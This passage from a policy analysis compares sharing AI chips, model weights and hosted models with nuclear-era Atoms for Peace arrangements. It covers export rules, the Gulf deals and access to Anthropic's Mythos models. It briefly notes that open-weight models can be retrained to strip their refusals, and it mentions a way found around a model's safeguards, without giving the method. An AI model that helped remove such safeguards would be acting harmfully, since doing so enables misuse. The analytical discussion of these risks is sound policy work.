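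distance in km ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100t

If a server in Singapore receives the reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. It cannot be in China, whose nearest coast is almost twice as far away. A slower reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since a congested network also causes delays. A smuggler cannot make the signal travel faster, but could cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and giving it to another machine close enough to the server.

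By the end of 2025 such checks were still mainly proposals. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it. The bill would require controlled chips to have some form of location verification within 180 days of its becoming law. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 recommended exploring the idea. In December Nvidia described monitoring software that could show where a customer's chips are, but customers would choose whether to install it.

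Knowing a chip's location would help investigators and make threats of punishment more credible, but it would not switch the chip off. O'Keefe raises the more speculative possibility of mechanisms inside exported chips that block certain risky uses. These could reassure the supplier but can also lose it sales, because buyers have reason to dislike them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip, and the company replied publicly that its products had no kill switches and should not have them.

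### A trillion numbers in two hours

A supplier that gives a recipient model weights is in a much weaker position, because copying them costs almost nothing. Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, stored at one byte each. The file is about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. An internet connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second moves it in

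8.4 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,400 seconds, or about 2.3 hours

A model's weights would fit on a portable drive, and once a second copy exists, recovering the first achieves nothing. The Venezuelan uranium weighed less than many suitcases, but moving it required a shielded cask, a military escort and a special ship.

A supplier can slow theft from its own data centres by limiting how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, the same file would take 97 days to copy out. The limit does not work against a recipient that is supposed to have the file.

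Running the model is harder than copying it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 14 of them. Two standard servers with eight chips each would be enough, and Scher and colleagues priced 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Storing each parameter in half a byte would shrink the file enough to fit on one server, usually with a small loss of quality. A user could also rent 16 chips for $40 an hour at $2.50 per chip-hour, a common price in 2025.

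These costs would prevent some poor ministries and amateur criminals from running a large model. Most governments could still afford to run a few copies, though a supplier that controls chips could limit wider use.

A supplier might be able to share weights without giving up control of them by encrypting the file so that only a protected processor in the recipient's data centre can read it. The processor would need a new key from the supplier every month, and without it the model would stop working. But the recipient would have physical access to the processor, and in October 2025 academic researchers showed that equipment costing under $1,000 could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. The encryption might stop an ordinary company, but a government laboratory would probably defeat it.

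Expertise is even harder to take back. When the United States restricted Chinese chip-making in October 2022, it barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories without a licence, and the equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The staff could leave within days, but their Chinese colleagues kept the knowledge they had gained from them.

### Sharing without a bargain

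An open-weight release gives everyone the same file, and the developer gets no enforceable commitments in return. The developer can attach a licence that forbids military use, but it often doesn't know who has downloaded the model and has no user accounts to close, so it can only withhold the next version.

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove its built-in protections. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within a month the American company Perplexity had published a version retrained to answer political questions that the Chinese original avoided. Many people welcomed that change, but the same technique can remove a model's refusal to help with weapons.

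Researchers are looking for protections that are harder to remove. In August 2025 a team from the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model then resisted further training on the subject, even after 10,000 steps. But it was small by frontier standards, and it could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. The approach makes misuse harder, which could be worthwhile even though it doesn't let a supplier take back what it has shared.

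Many recipients are drawn to open-weight models because the developer cannot control them after release. A ministry that runs one on its own machines can keep citizens' records in the country and need not worry that a foreign company will close its account. It can also avoid the high prices of the leading hosted models if it has enough work to keep its hardware busy.

Open weights also make it easier to adapt models to local languages and needs. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, released a model for South-East Asian languages built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. It had built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. Training something comparable from scratch would have cost far more. The programme could also change suppliers without asking any of them.

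Scrutiny is another benefit, though advocates sometimes overstate it. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model's internal workings, repeat one another's tests on the same version, and look for hidden flaws. But most developers publish weights without the training data, so outsiders often can't tell why a model behaves as it does. Switzerland's Apertus, which two universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, is more open because its developers also documented the data and methods.

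### How much harm an open release adds

Critics point out that criminals and hostile governments get these benefits too. To judge how much that matters, researchers compare the harm people could do after a release with the harm they could have done anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes search engines, textbooks, older open-weight models and hosted models whose protections an attacker can get around. A model may add very little by explaining something already available in a library, but it could add a lot by correcting a novice's mistakes in the laboratory.

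Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as a capable attacker might. The retrained model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. On this evidence, the release added little risk. But OpenAI was testing its own product and wanted to release it, and newer models have long since surpassed o3.

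The 2026 evidence is less reassuring for cyberattacks, since AISI found the open-weight GLM-5.2 only months behind the best closed models. How much risk its release added depends on what an attacker was using before. Someone who had relied on older open-weight models gained a clearly better tool, while someone who had been misusing a hosted model gained less capability but no longer had a company watching the traffic. Anthropic's discovery of the 2025 hacking campaign shows that hosted models also get misused, but that a supplier can sometimes notice and stop it.

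Small increases in harm can also add up. Suppose each new open-weight model raises expected harm by 5 per cent over the previous one. Every developer could truthfully call its own release a marginal change, yet after ten releases expected harm would be 63 per cent higher. Regulators should therefore compare each new model with a fixed baseline as well as with the most recent models.

The evidence up to mid-2026 shows neither that every open release is dangerous nor that the next one will be safe. A developer can fix a flaw in a hosted model for every user, but not once it has published the weights. This is a reason to delay releasing an unusually capable model while defenders use it to repair weaknesses, since recipients would wait only a few months but a mistaken release is permanent.

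### Who can pull the plug

Anything that makes access easier to withdraw also makes the recipient easier to threaten, so the recipient may see the supplier's enforcement as coercion. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared AI to push weaker states into policies against their own interests. They add that people who want technological self-determination would see this as a fault, but those who want geopolitical influence may see it as an advantage.

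A recipient can lose access without breaking any promise. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email and other services in India, although India had not sanctioned the company. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A hospital or tax office that depends on a hosted AI model could suffer much more from a short interruption.

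Even a small annual risk of losing access adds up over the life of a public system. If a ministry expects a 5 per cent chance each year of losing access for reasons unrelated to its conduct, its chance of keeping access for ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. The ministry might reasonably choose an open-weight model that is less capable but certain to keep running.

Several governments outside the two leading AI powers have made the same point in public. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said his country was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant powers and giant cloud companies. Indian prime minister Narendra Modi called for open-source AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, saying it would increase trust and transparency. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed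 a $60 billion fund to build up AI on the continent. China has made open models part of its diplomacy, which suits this demand well.

These speeches show what governments want more clearly than what they will pay for. Building a national model and the data centre to run it is expensive, and a country that runs Qwen on American chips still depends on two foreign suppliers. But a supplier that offers only hosted access should expect these governments to ask what protects them from losing it.

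Recipients can have some protection against being cut off even if suppliers can still withdraw what they share. The IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019, enough to fill the core of a large power reactor. A country can apply to buy from the reserve if its usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons and the agency has found no diversion of its nuclear material, but not if it lost its supply because it broke its safeguards agreement.

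Proposals for AI include parts of a similar arrangement. O'Keefe suggests that members of Chips for Peace adopt procedures to limit unilateral action by the most powerful members. Sastry and colleagues discuss giving several parties joint control over risky training runs. A comparable rule for access could require several members to agree before cutting off a country, and to give it enough notice to move essential services elsewhere.

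A fuel reserve would be harder to replicate for AI. Low-enriched uranium can be stored for years and still work just as well. A neutral body could hold a frontier model's weights and run the model for countries that had lost access unfairly, but it would fall behind within months without new versions from its developer, which might be the same company that had cut those countries off.

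## Firms as the main suppliers of AI

The company that develops an AI model usually decides which countries can use it and what they pay. Under Atoms for Peace, the US government made most of those decisions, although private companies built many of the reactors. A government that wants to trade AI access for restraint has to persuade companies that it doesn't own and that already sell to most of the world.

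### Fuel the government owned

An American company that wanted to export a reactor needed an agreement between governments as well as an export licence. General Electric built India's Tarapur power station under a contract signed in 1964, a year after the United States signed an agreement with India to supply the station's enriched uranium.

The government also owned the fuel. Until 1964, American law did not let private companies own enriched uranium. Under the standard early agreement for a research reactor, the government leased the recipient up to six kilograms of uranium-235 rather than selling it. Even after Congress allowed private ownership, the government ran all of the country's enrichment plants until it sold the business in 1998. The requirement for an agreement between governments is still in force, which shows that Washington could set conditions without owning the fuel, although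 ownership strengthened its position.

The United States had to negotiate its nuclear agreements one country at a time, but AI companies rarely wait for governments to sign agreements before supplying their products. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one for every seven people in the world. The Indian company Tata Consultancy Services will give Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries under a single commercial partnership.

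### How companies choose their customers

AI developers generally publish a list of the countries they serve. In June 2024 OpenAI warned software developers in China and other unlisted places that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. The block did not bind Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud and said that eligible Chinese customers could keep using them in data centres outside China.

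Firms sometimes withhold models for reasons unrelated to security. In July 2024 Meta decided not to release a model that could interpret images in the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation. Its licence for the Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Meta imposed the restriction without a request from the US government or any broken promise by the EU.

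Anthropic considers a customer's ownership as well as its location, as its September 2025 rule on Chinese-owned companies showed. Attack of the Fanboy's *The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned it* reports the company's claim that it gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure, but the policy went further than American law required at the time.

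### Data centres for partner countries

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, the closest thing to a company-run Atoms for Peace. The company offers to help governments build domestic data centres and adapt ChatGPT for their citizens, and it coordinates the projects with the US government. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the programme as typical of the Trump administration's preference for bilateral deals that include AI developers.

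In the 1950s, the United States subsidised research reactors abroad. OpenAI's partner countries instead help pay for the data centres built on their territory, and OpenAI also wanted them to invest in Stargate, its data-centre project in the United States. Under the plan for Norway announced in July 2025, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker would jointly own the data centre, and OpenAI would be a customer.

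The largest project is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. According to Egan, the United States would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Emirati company G42 would build the first gigawatt for OpenAI, which would operate it with Oracle. G42 would receive a fifth of the imported chips and American companies the rest, according to press reports.

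In return, the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large as its own, and to align its national security rules with American ones to keep chips from reaching other countries. The published promises did not limit what AI the UAE could develop. OpenAI also said the UAE would make ChatGPT available nationwide.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warned in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* that a Gulf company receiving more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would be on track to build frontier-scale data centres. They count one Nvidia GB200 chip as about 2.5 H100s. If all the UAE's chips were GB200s, G42's fifth would come to 250,000 H100-equivalents a year, or 500,000 over two years. That would exceed their threshold even though American companies received the other four-fifths.

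They would prefer large shipments to go to American subsidiaries or joint ventures with American companies, because US officials could hold those companies responsible. But they concede that American companies have limited knowledge of what customers do with their chips. Like Belfield, they would enforce the conditions by threatening to refuse future chips, which a buyer will need within three to five years. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, so most of the promised supply still depended on later decisions.

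The concessions they suggest are mostly about China. The United States could ask Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and chips, or to end joint military exercises with China. They also warn against accepting promises of investment already under way. A host that met all these demands would be a closer American ally, but would not necessarily build or use AI more safely.

### Who received the restricted cyber models

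Ordinary AI models are too widely available for an offer of access to secure much restraint in return. Such a bargain needs a scarce benefit, and the 2026 models with advanced cyber abilities come much closer to providing one. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. The company withheld the model from public release and gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* counts 12 named launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. According to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos*, the only foreign recipient at first was Britain's AISI.

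At first, foreign customers applied directly to Anthropic. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026), Anthropic's regional head announced the plan to give British banks access to the model. A day later, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Indian payment companies were asking Anthropic for access so they could test their own systems.

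Anthropic then proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, and the White House objected. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* gives security as the main reason. Some officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work. The objection was informal pressure, since the Commerce Department had not yet claimed any power to license the model.

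Governments soon started asking Washington for access as well. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, discussed it with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told her it would take about two weeks, though it took about three. In the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), she thanked the American side for honouring a commitment between the two countries. She also called the arrangement "a transaction between private-sector parties" and said her government had paid nothing.

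Japan's access came with a larger expansion on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Business Today (2026) relays a *Financial Times* list of 14 of the countries. Thirteen are high-income countries, and the other is India. The list includes no African, Latin American or South-East Asian country.

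Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newer Mythos 5 model or to Fable 5, a public version with stronger safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for an approved list of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions.

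| Recipient | Model and date | Known terms | Who was involved in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Safety testing | Anthropic |
| About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | Mythos Preview, June 2026 | Meet Anthropic's security requirements | Anthropic, after talks with the US government |
| Japan's government and some financial institutions, as part of that expansion | Mythos Preview, June 2026 | Private contracts, no Japanese government payment | Anthropic and the US Treasury |
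| More than 100 American organisations | Mythos 5, June 2026 | A place on the government's list | Anthropic and the US Commerce Department |
| EU cybersecurity agency (ENISA) | Mythos 5, September 2026 | Testing, without the newer Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic and the European Commission, after the US restrictions ended |

The EU negotiated for months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports long arguments over the type and scope of ENISA's access. AISI was among the first to test the original Mythos but did not receive Mythos 5.1, according to an unnamed source. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA is also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities.

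None of the published terms required a foreign government to restrain its own AI development. Recipients had to protect the model and use it for defence, which makes these deals more like the controlled sale of a dangerous tool than an exchange of access for restraint. Anthropic may also have wanted access in return. Info.sk reported in June that the two sides still had to settle what access to EU systems the company would get. Under the nuclear agreements, a government or the IAEA held a similar right to inspect the recipient's facilities.

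### Whether a state can offer what it does not own

Japan's experience shows that a state can sometimes deliver a private company's product. Bessent promised access to Mythos, and Japanese institutions got it. But Anthropic was already planning to expand access, and the promise would have been much harder to keep if the company had refused.

Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Attack of the Fanboy adds that the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defence. A government that struggles to get a model on its own terms can't safely guarantee another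 country access to it for ten years.

The EU's wait also suggests that access to AI depends on firms as well as governments. Washington lifted its restrictions on 30 June, but ENISA's access was confirmed only ten weeks later, on 10 September. The government may still have caused some of the delay, since Chatham House reported in July that Anthropic was coordinating its international expansion with officials. The rest came from negotiations over matters that American permission could not settle, such as which version ENISA would receive.

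Governments can offer other countries AI they do not own by buying access to it. The United States could buy a block of computing time from several companies and allot it to partner countries, which would give it something definite to promise. Before making that promise, it would need contracts that obliged the companies to keep the service running and provide new versions.

### Whether licensing gives enough control

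Supporters of export licensing can reply that Washington can bargain with a model it does not own, because it can forbid the company to share the model. Washington used this power in the June order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, and the company announced the same day that it was complying. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

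The order was also clumsy because it was meant for foreign nationals but cut off every American user too. Anthropic said the government had shown it only a minor way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the government published no evidence and reversed the order after 18 days.

The order's legal basis is uncertain. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, lawyers at Mayer Brown explain that the department had never before treated access to a model over the internet as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may have lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with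 employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

A licence would have limits even if the courts upheld it. It lets a company sell, but does not require it to sell at a price the recipient can afford or to supply the next version. The recipient therefore depends on two decisions. Suppose it expects a 90 per cent chance that the government will keep allowing access and an 80 per cent chance that the company will keep providing it. If these chances are independent, access survives with a probability of

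0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

In the first example of the earlier condition for keeping a promise, the threat of expulsion deterred breaches worth up to 40. If the recipient expects only 72 per cent of the benefit even when it complies, the threat deters breaches worth up to about 29. A licensing power that makes the threat of withdrawal more believable can therefore weaken the bargain, because it also makes the recipient less confident of getting the reward.

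French president Emmanuel Macron made a similar point at the G7 summit in June, where leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. According to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, he argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the same summit that democratic governments should make the rules for AI. Less than two weeks later, after OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Altman objected to "the government picking the customers".

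Altman's two statements are compatible. A government can publish conditions that any country may meet, or it can approve customers one by one without explaining its choices. Nuclear export law combines the two, requiring an agreement first and individual licences afterwards, and this works even when private companies own everything being sold. Licensing could probably work the same way for hosted AI if the recipient knew in advance what it had to do and the company had agreed to supply it.

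Time also matters more for AI than for nuclear technology. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. A licence for one American company's model will be worth little to a recipient that can soon get a similar model from a country that does not require a licence.

### Terms of service and agreements between states

Companies set conditions through their terms of service, which customers accept when they open an account. For hosted models, these conditions can be easier to enforce than a promise to use nuclear technology peacefully. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. IAEA inspectors have no comparable record of everything that happened inside a reactor. Anthropic admitted that the policy hurt its relations with customers,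 so a less determined company might have dropped it.

A developer's terms of service bind its customers but not their governments. If a bank misuses a model, the developer can close the bank's account, but it cannot make the bank's government prosecute anyone, pass a law or admit inspectors to a data centre that runs another company's model. A nuclear cooperation agreement, by contrast, makes the recipient government answerable for what happens to the goods on its territory, even when a private operator holds them.

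The company can also change its terms on its own. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. No foreign government had a vote on either change, whereas both parties must consent to amend an agreement between states.

States break agreements too. After Congress tightened nuclear export law in 1978, the United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur plant, despite promising in 1963 to do so. India could at least appeal to the text of the agreement, and in 1982 the two governments arranged for France to supply the fuel instead. A ministry that loses its account with an AI company normally has only the remedies in a contract the company drafted.

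Sales incentives make a company's conditions harder to rely on. Every refusal costs it revenue, and a rival may take the customer. In May, OpenAI had already given the EU access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model while Anthropic was still negotiating with Brussels, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*. That was probably good for European security, but a customer could also switch suppliers to escape a strict condition. If five companies each had an 80 per cent chance of enforcing the condition, and decided independently, the chance that all five would enforce it would be 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI also plan to sell shares to the public, and shareholders may be less patient about lost sales.

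Anthropic's record shows that a company can put its conditions ahead of revenue, at least for a while. Governments have relaxed their conditions when they had other interests, as the United States did with India. The main advantage of an agreement between states is that it can apply to every supplier in a country. If American law required all developers to refuse the same customer, the strictest company would no longer lose business to its American rivals, although the customer could still turn to a Chinese developer.

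## What the United States, China and the United Nations offer

Governments have begun to make their own offers alongside the companies' offers. Most American conditions are meant to keep chips and models out of Chinese hands or to win customers from Chinese suppliers. China publishes few conditions, and the United Nations has little to give. None of their published terms require recipients to regulate dangerous AI at home as a condition of access, as Chips for Peace would.

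### Chip quotas for most of the world

The AI Diffusion Rule, published by President Joe Biden's administration in January 2025, came closest to a general system for giving countries access to chips in exchange for accepting conditions. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) explains how the rule sorted countries into three groups. A small group of close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained barred from buying them. The rest formed a large middle group subject to quotas.

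A company in the middle group could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. For larger orders, each country had a quota of 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027, which the United States would double if that country's government signed an agreement to adopt American technology standards and protections.

At the training speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. A country that put its whole quota in one place could have completed such a run without signing anything. The quotas would have kept middle-group countries behind the frontier as it advanced, without excluding them from AI.

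Chips sent to companies approved as meeting US security requirements did not count towards the host country's quota. Firms based almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries could apply. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists the requirements, which covered ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and staff. They included the strictest standard the US government sets for unclassified cloud services.

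Under the rule, an approved foreign firm that secured its data centres could have bought about 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. That is more than three times the 100,000 that a whole country could get by signing an agreement.

The rule also restricted the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies could not store them in embargoed countries and could export them only to firms based in the allied group, under strict security. The rule did not restrict open-weight models, so a developer could still publish a model for the whole world.

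Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy liked the rule's basic structure but criticised several details. A buyer could abuse the licence-free allowance by setting up shell companies. Thirty shell companies could have imported 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the three-year national quota. The allied group left out Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, and the rule gave countries no way to join it. A government in the middle group could bargain for a larger quota but not for equal treatment, a problem similar to the old complaint about the NPT.

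President Donald Trump's administration announced that it was rescinding the rule just before exporters had to start complying with its main limits on 15 May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the uncertainty in the meantime over which parts still applied. The rule was therefore never a test of whether governments would accept conditions in exchange for more chips.

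### The Gulf deals

The Trump administration preferred to bargain with one government at a time. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned that officials could not negotiate dozens of such deals at once. The Biden administration took months to help broker a single agreement between Microsoft and G42 and never reached a broader one with the UAE.

In the May 2025 agreement, the United States promised the UAE far more chips than Biden's quota would have allowed, in return for investment and aligned security rules. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said the agreement contained strong guarantees against the chips being diverted, but Egan points out that the details were still secret two months later.

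Saudi Arabia received a set of company deals instead of one large agreement. In the first phase, Humain, an AI company that the Saudi sovereign wealth fund had just created, could buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. If each had the power of 2.5 H100s, the total would be 45,000 H100-equivalents, a little under the country's three-year quota under the Diffusion Rule. The Saudi company DataVolt also announced a $20 billion partnership with Super Micro to build data centres and energy infrastructure in Saudi Arabia and the United States. Huawei was still Saudi Arabia's main supplier of 5G equipment, so the deals evidently did not require a complete break with Chinese technology.

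Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy listed the protections that a good deal would contain:

- Companies that receive many chips would cut their financial ties to China and Russia and remove equipment from blacklisted firms such as Huawei.
- Large data centres would follow American guidance on running AI systems securely.
- Chinese customers could not use the chips remotely to train advanced models or for military and intelligence work.
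- Companies would ask Washington before re-exporting chips, and would regularly report where the chips were.

Nearly all of these protections guard against theft or diversion. Apart from the limits on Chinese customers, they would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model in a well-guarded data centre.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy 35,000 top chips, about a third of the company's reported share for the first year. Humain received the same permission, and both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. The authorisations don't show how many chips have arrived.

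A year later, American rules for the UAE became more formal. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going there unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

### Conditions for computing power abroad

In a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), published two months after the Gulf announcements, Egan proposed a more systematic approach. The United States and its closest allies would keep the largest training centres. Other partners would receive less powerful computing capacity if they met security standards, checked their customers and prevented diversion to China. She suggested using the Diffusion Rule's security requirements as a starting point.

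The conditions and benefits would vary by country. Brazil would have to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power there. In return, it would receive chips and help with using AI in areas such as farming. The UAE could help pay for data centres in poorer countries, as G42 and Microsoft planned to do with a $1 billion project in Kenya. American companies would keep enough ownership to enforce the safeguards.

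Egan also proposed subsidised computing credits for universities, governments and charities in partner countries. She argued that useful applications would make governments less eager to build their own frontier data centres. Like O'Keefe, she wants to offer benefits that do not help a recipient build a rival AI industry.

Her most useful suggestion for recipients is confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory during processing, so that even the cloud provider cannot read it. This could reassure a ministry that wants to use American machines without exposing its records to American companies or courts, but it does not stop the supplier from closing the account.

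An inspector could check most of Egan's conditions, because they concern who holds the chips and who rents them. The November 2026 rule shows how this might work by making exporters collect records of the customer checks that foreign data centres carry out. According to The National Law Review, a data centre's failure to provide enough information counts as a warning sign. No comparable record would show whether a government was using its own data centre to monitor political opponents.

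### Packages of American technology

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The department's International Trade Administration set out the terms in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A consortium is a group of companies that together supply chips and data centres, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health or agriculture.

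Most of the conditions apply to the sellers. An American company must lead each consortium, and American content should normally make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value. Americans must usually own at least 51 per cent of the company behind the model. No consortium may include companies from a "country of concern", a legal category that covers China, or offer open-weight models from Chinese developers.

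Buyers can insist on a local supplier only in exceptional cases. A foreign company may provide the main hardware or the model for a package sold in its own country if American officials decide that this serves the US national interest. This gives some room to a government that wants its own AI industry.

Under the notice, Washington does not ask a buyer's government to regulate frontier AI or accept inspectors. Sellers must still obtain any export licence the law requires, and must describe the likely uses and customers. Washington mainly wants the sale itself. Officials look more favourably on a proposal if the buyer might otherwise choose technology from a country of concern. William Kimmitt, who runs the International Trade Administration, said the programme would help to build the world's AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values".

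Companies that join can receive government introductions to foreign buyers, faster review of licence applications and referrals for public finance, but the government guarantees none of these. Proposals need not include training for local staff or investment in electricity or internet connections, although these are among the things poorer countries need most.

By July 2026 companies had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the department selected 33 consortia under 19 lead companies and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "super intelligence". Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* explains that selected consortia receive government support but no export contract. A second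 route, for groups formed around a particular foreign deal, was due to open on 30 November.

Some of those sales would probably have happened without the programme. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that Salesforce was chosen for priority export reviews, but the company already sold business software around the world. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration not to use the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

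### Pax Silica

The State Department launched a separate coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chip-making equipment to data centres. By June 2026 fifteen countries had signed its declaration and Taiwan had endorsed its principles separately, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). Its members include Qatar, which can invest capital, and Israel, which has many chip designers.

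Pax Silica is more like a trade alliance than like Atoms for Peace, because most members are suppliers as well as recipients. They gain a share of joint projects and closer ties to American companies. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that in August the State Department began a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies. The coalition's main chip project, a factory in Israel called Fort Foundry One, was still at the planning stage in June.

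Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser who wrote the *Tribune* article, argues that these ties will last because a country that builds its digital systems on American chips, cloud services and models would need decades to replace them. He presents this as a strength, but it is also a reason for a government to hesitate before joining. He warns that the coalition will provoke a backlash if Washington treats its partners as vassals.

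Membership did not protect Israel from new American restrictions. Israel joined in January 2026, yet under the November rule Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized". Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers without separate approval. The rule also introduced new licence requirements for five countries, including Singapore, another signatory. A government considering joining to secure reliable access would have reason to ask for a firmer commitment.

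### What China offers

China set out its offer in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The plan calls on governments to help developing countries build computing infrastructure, train people and improve their data. It supports international open-source communities and recommends risk assessments and safety testing. These are recommendations, so a country can accept Chinese help without following them.

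On the same day, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China wants to base in Shanghai. He said AI might become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with the Global South. President Xi Jinping promoted the organisation to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. The organisation would give developing countries a forum outside American control, but China would have considerable influence over its rules.

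China had made a more specific promise in September 2024, to hold ten AI workshops, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. The workshops meet a real need, but ten can reach only a tiny share of the people who need training.

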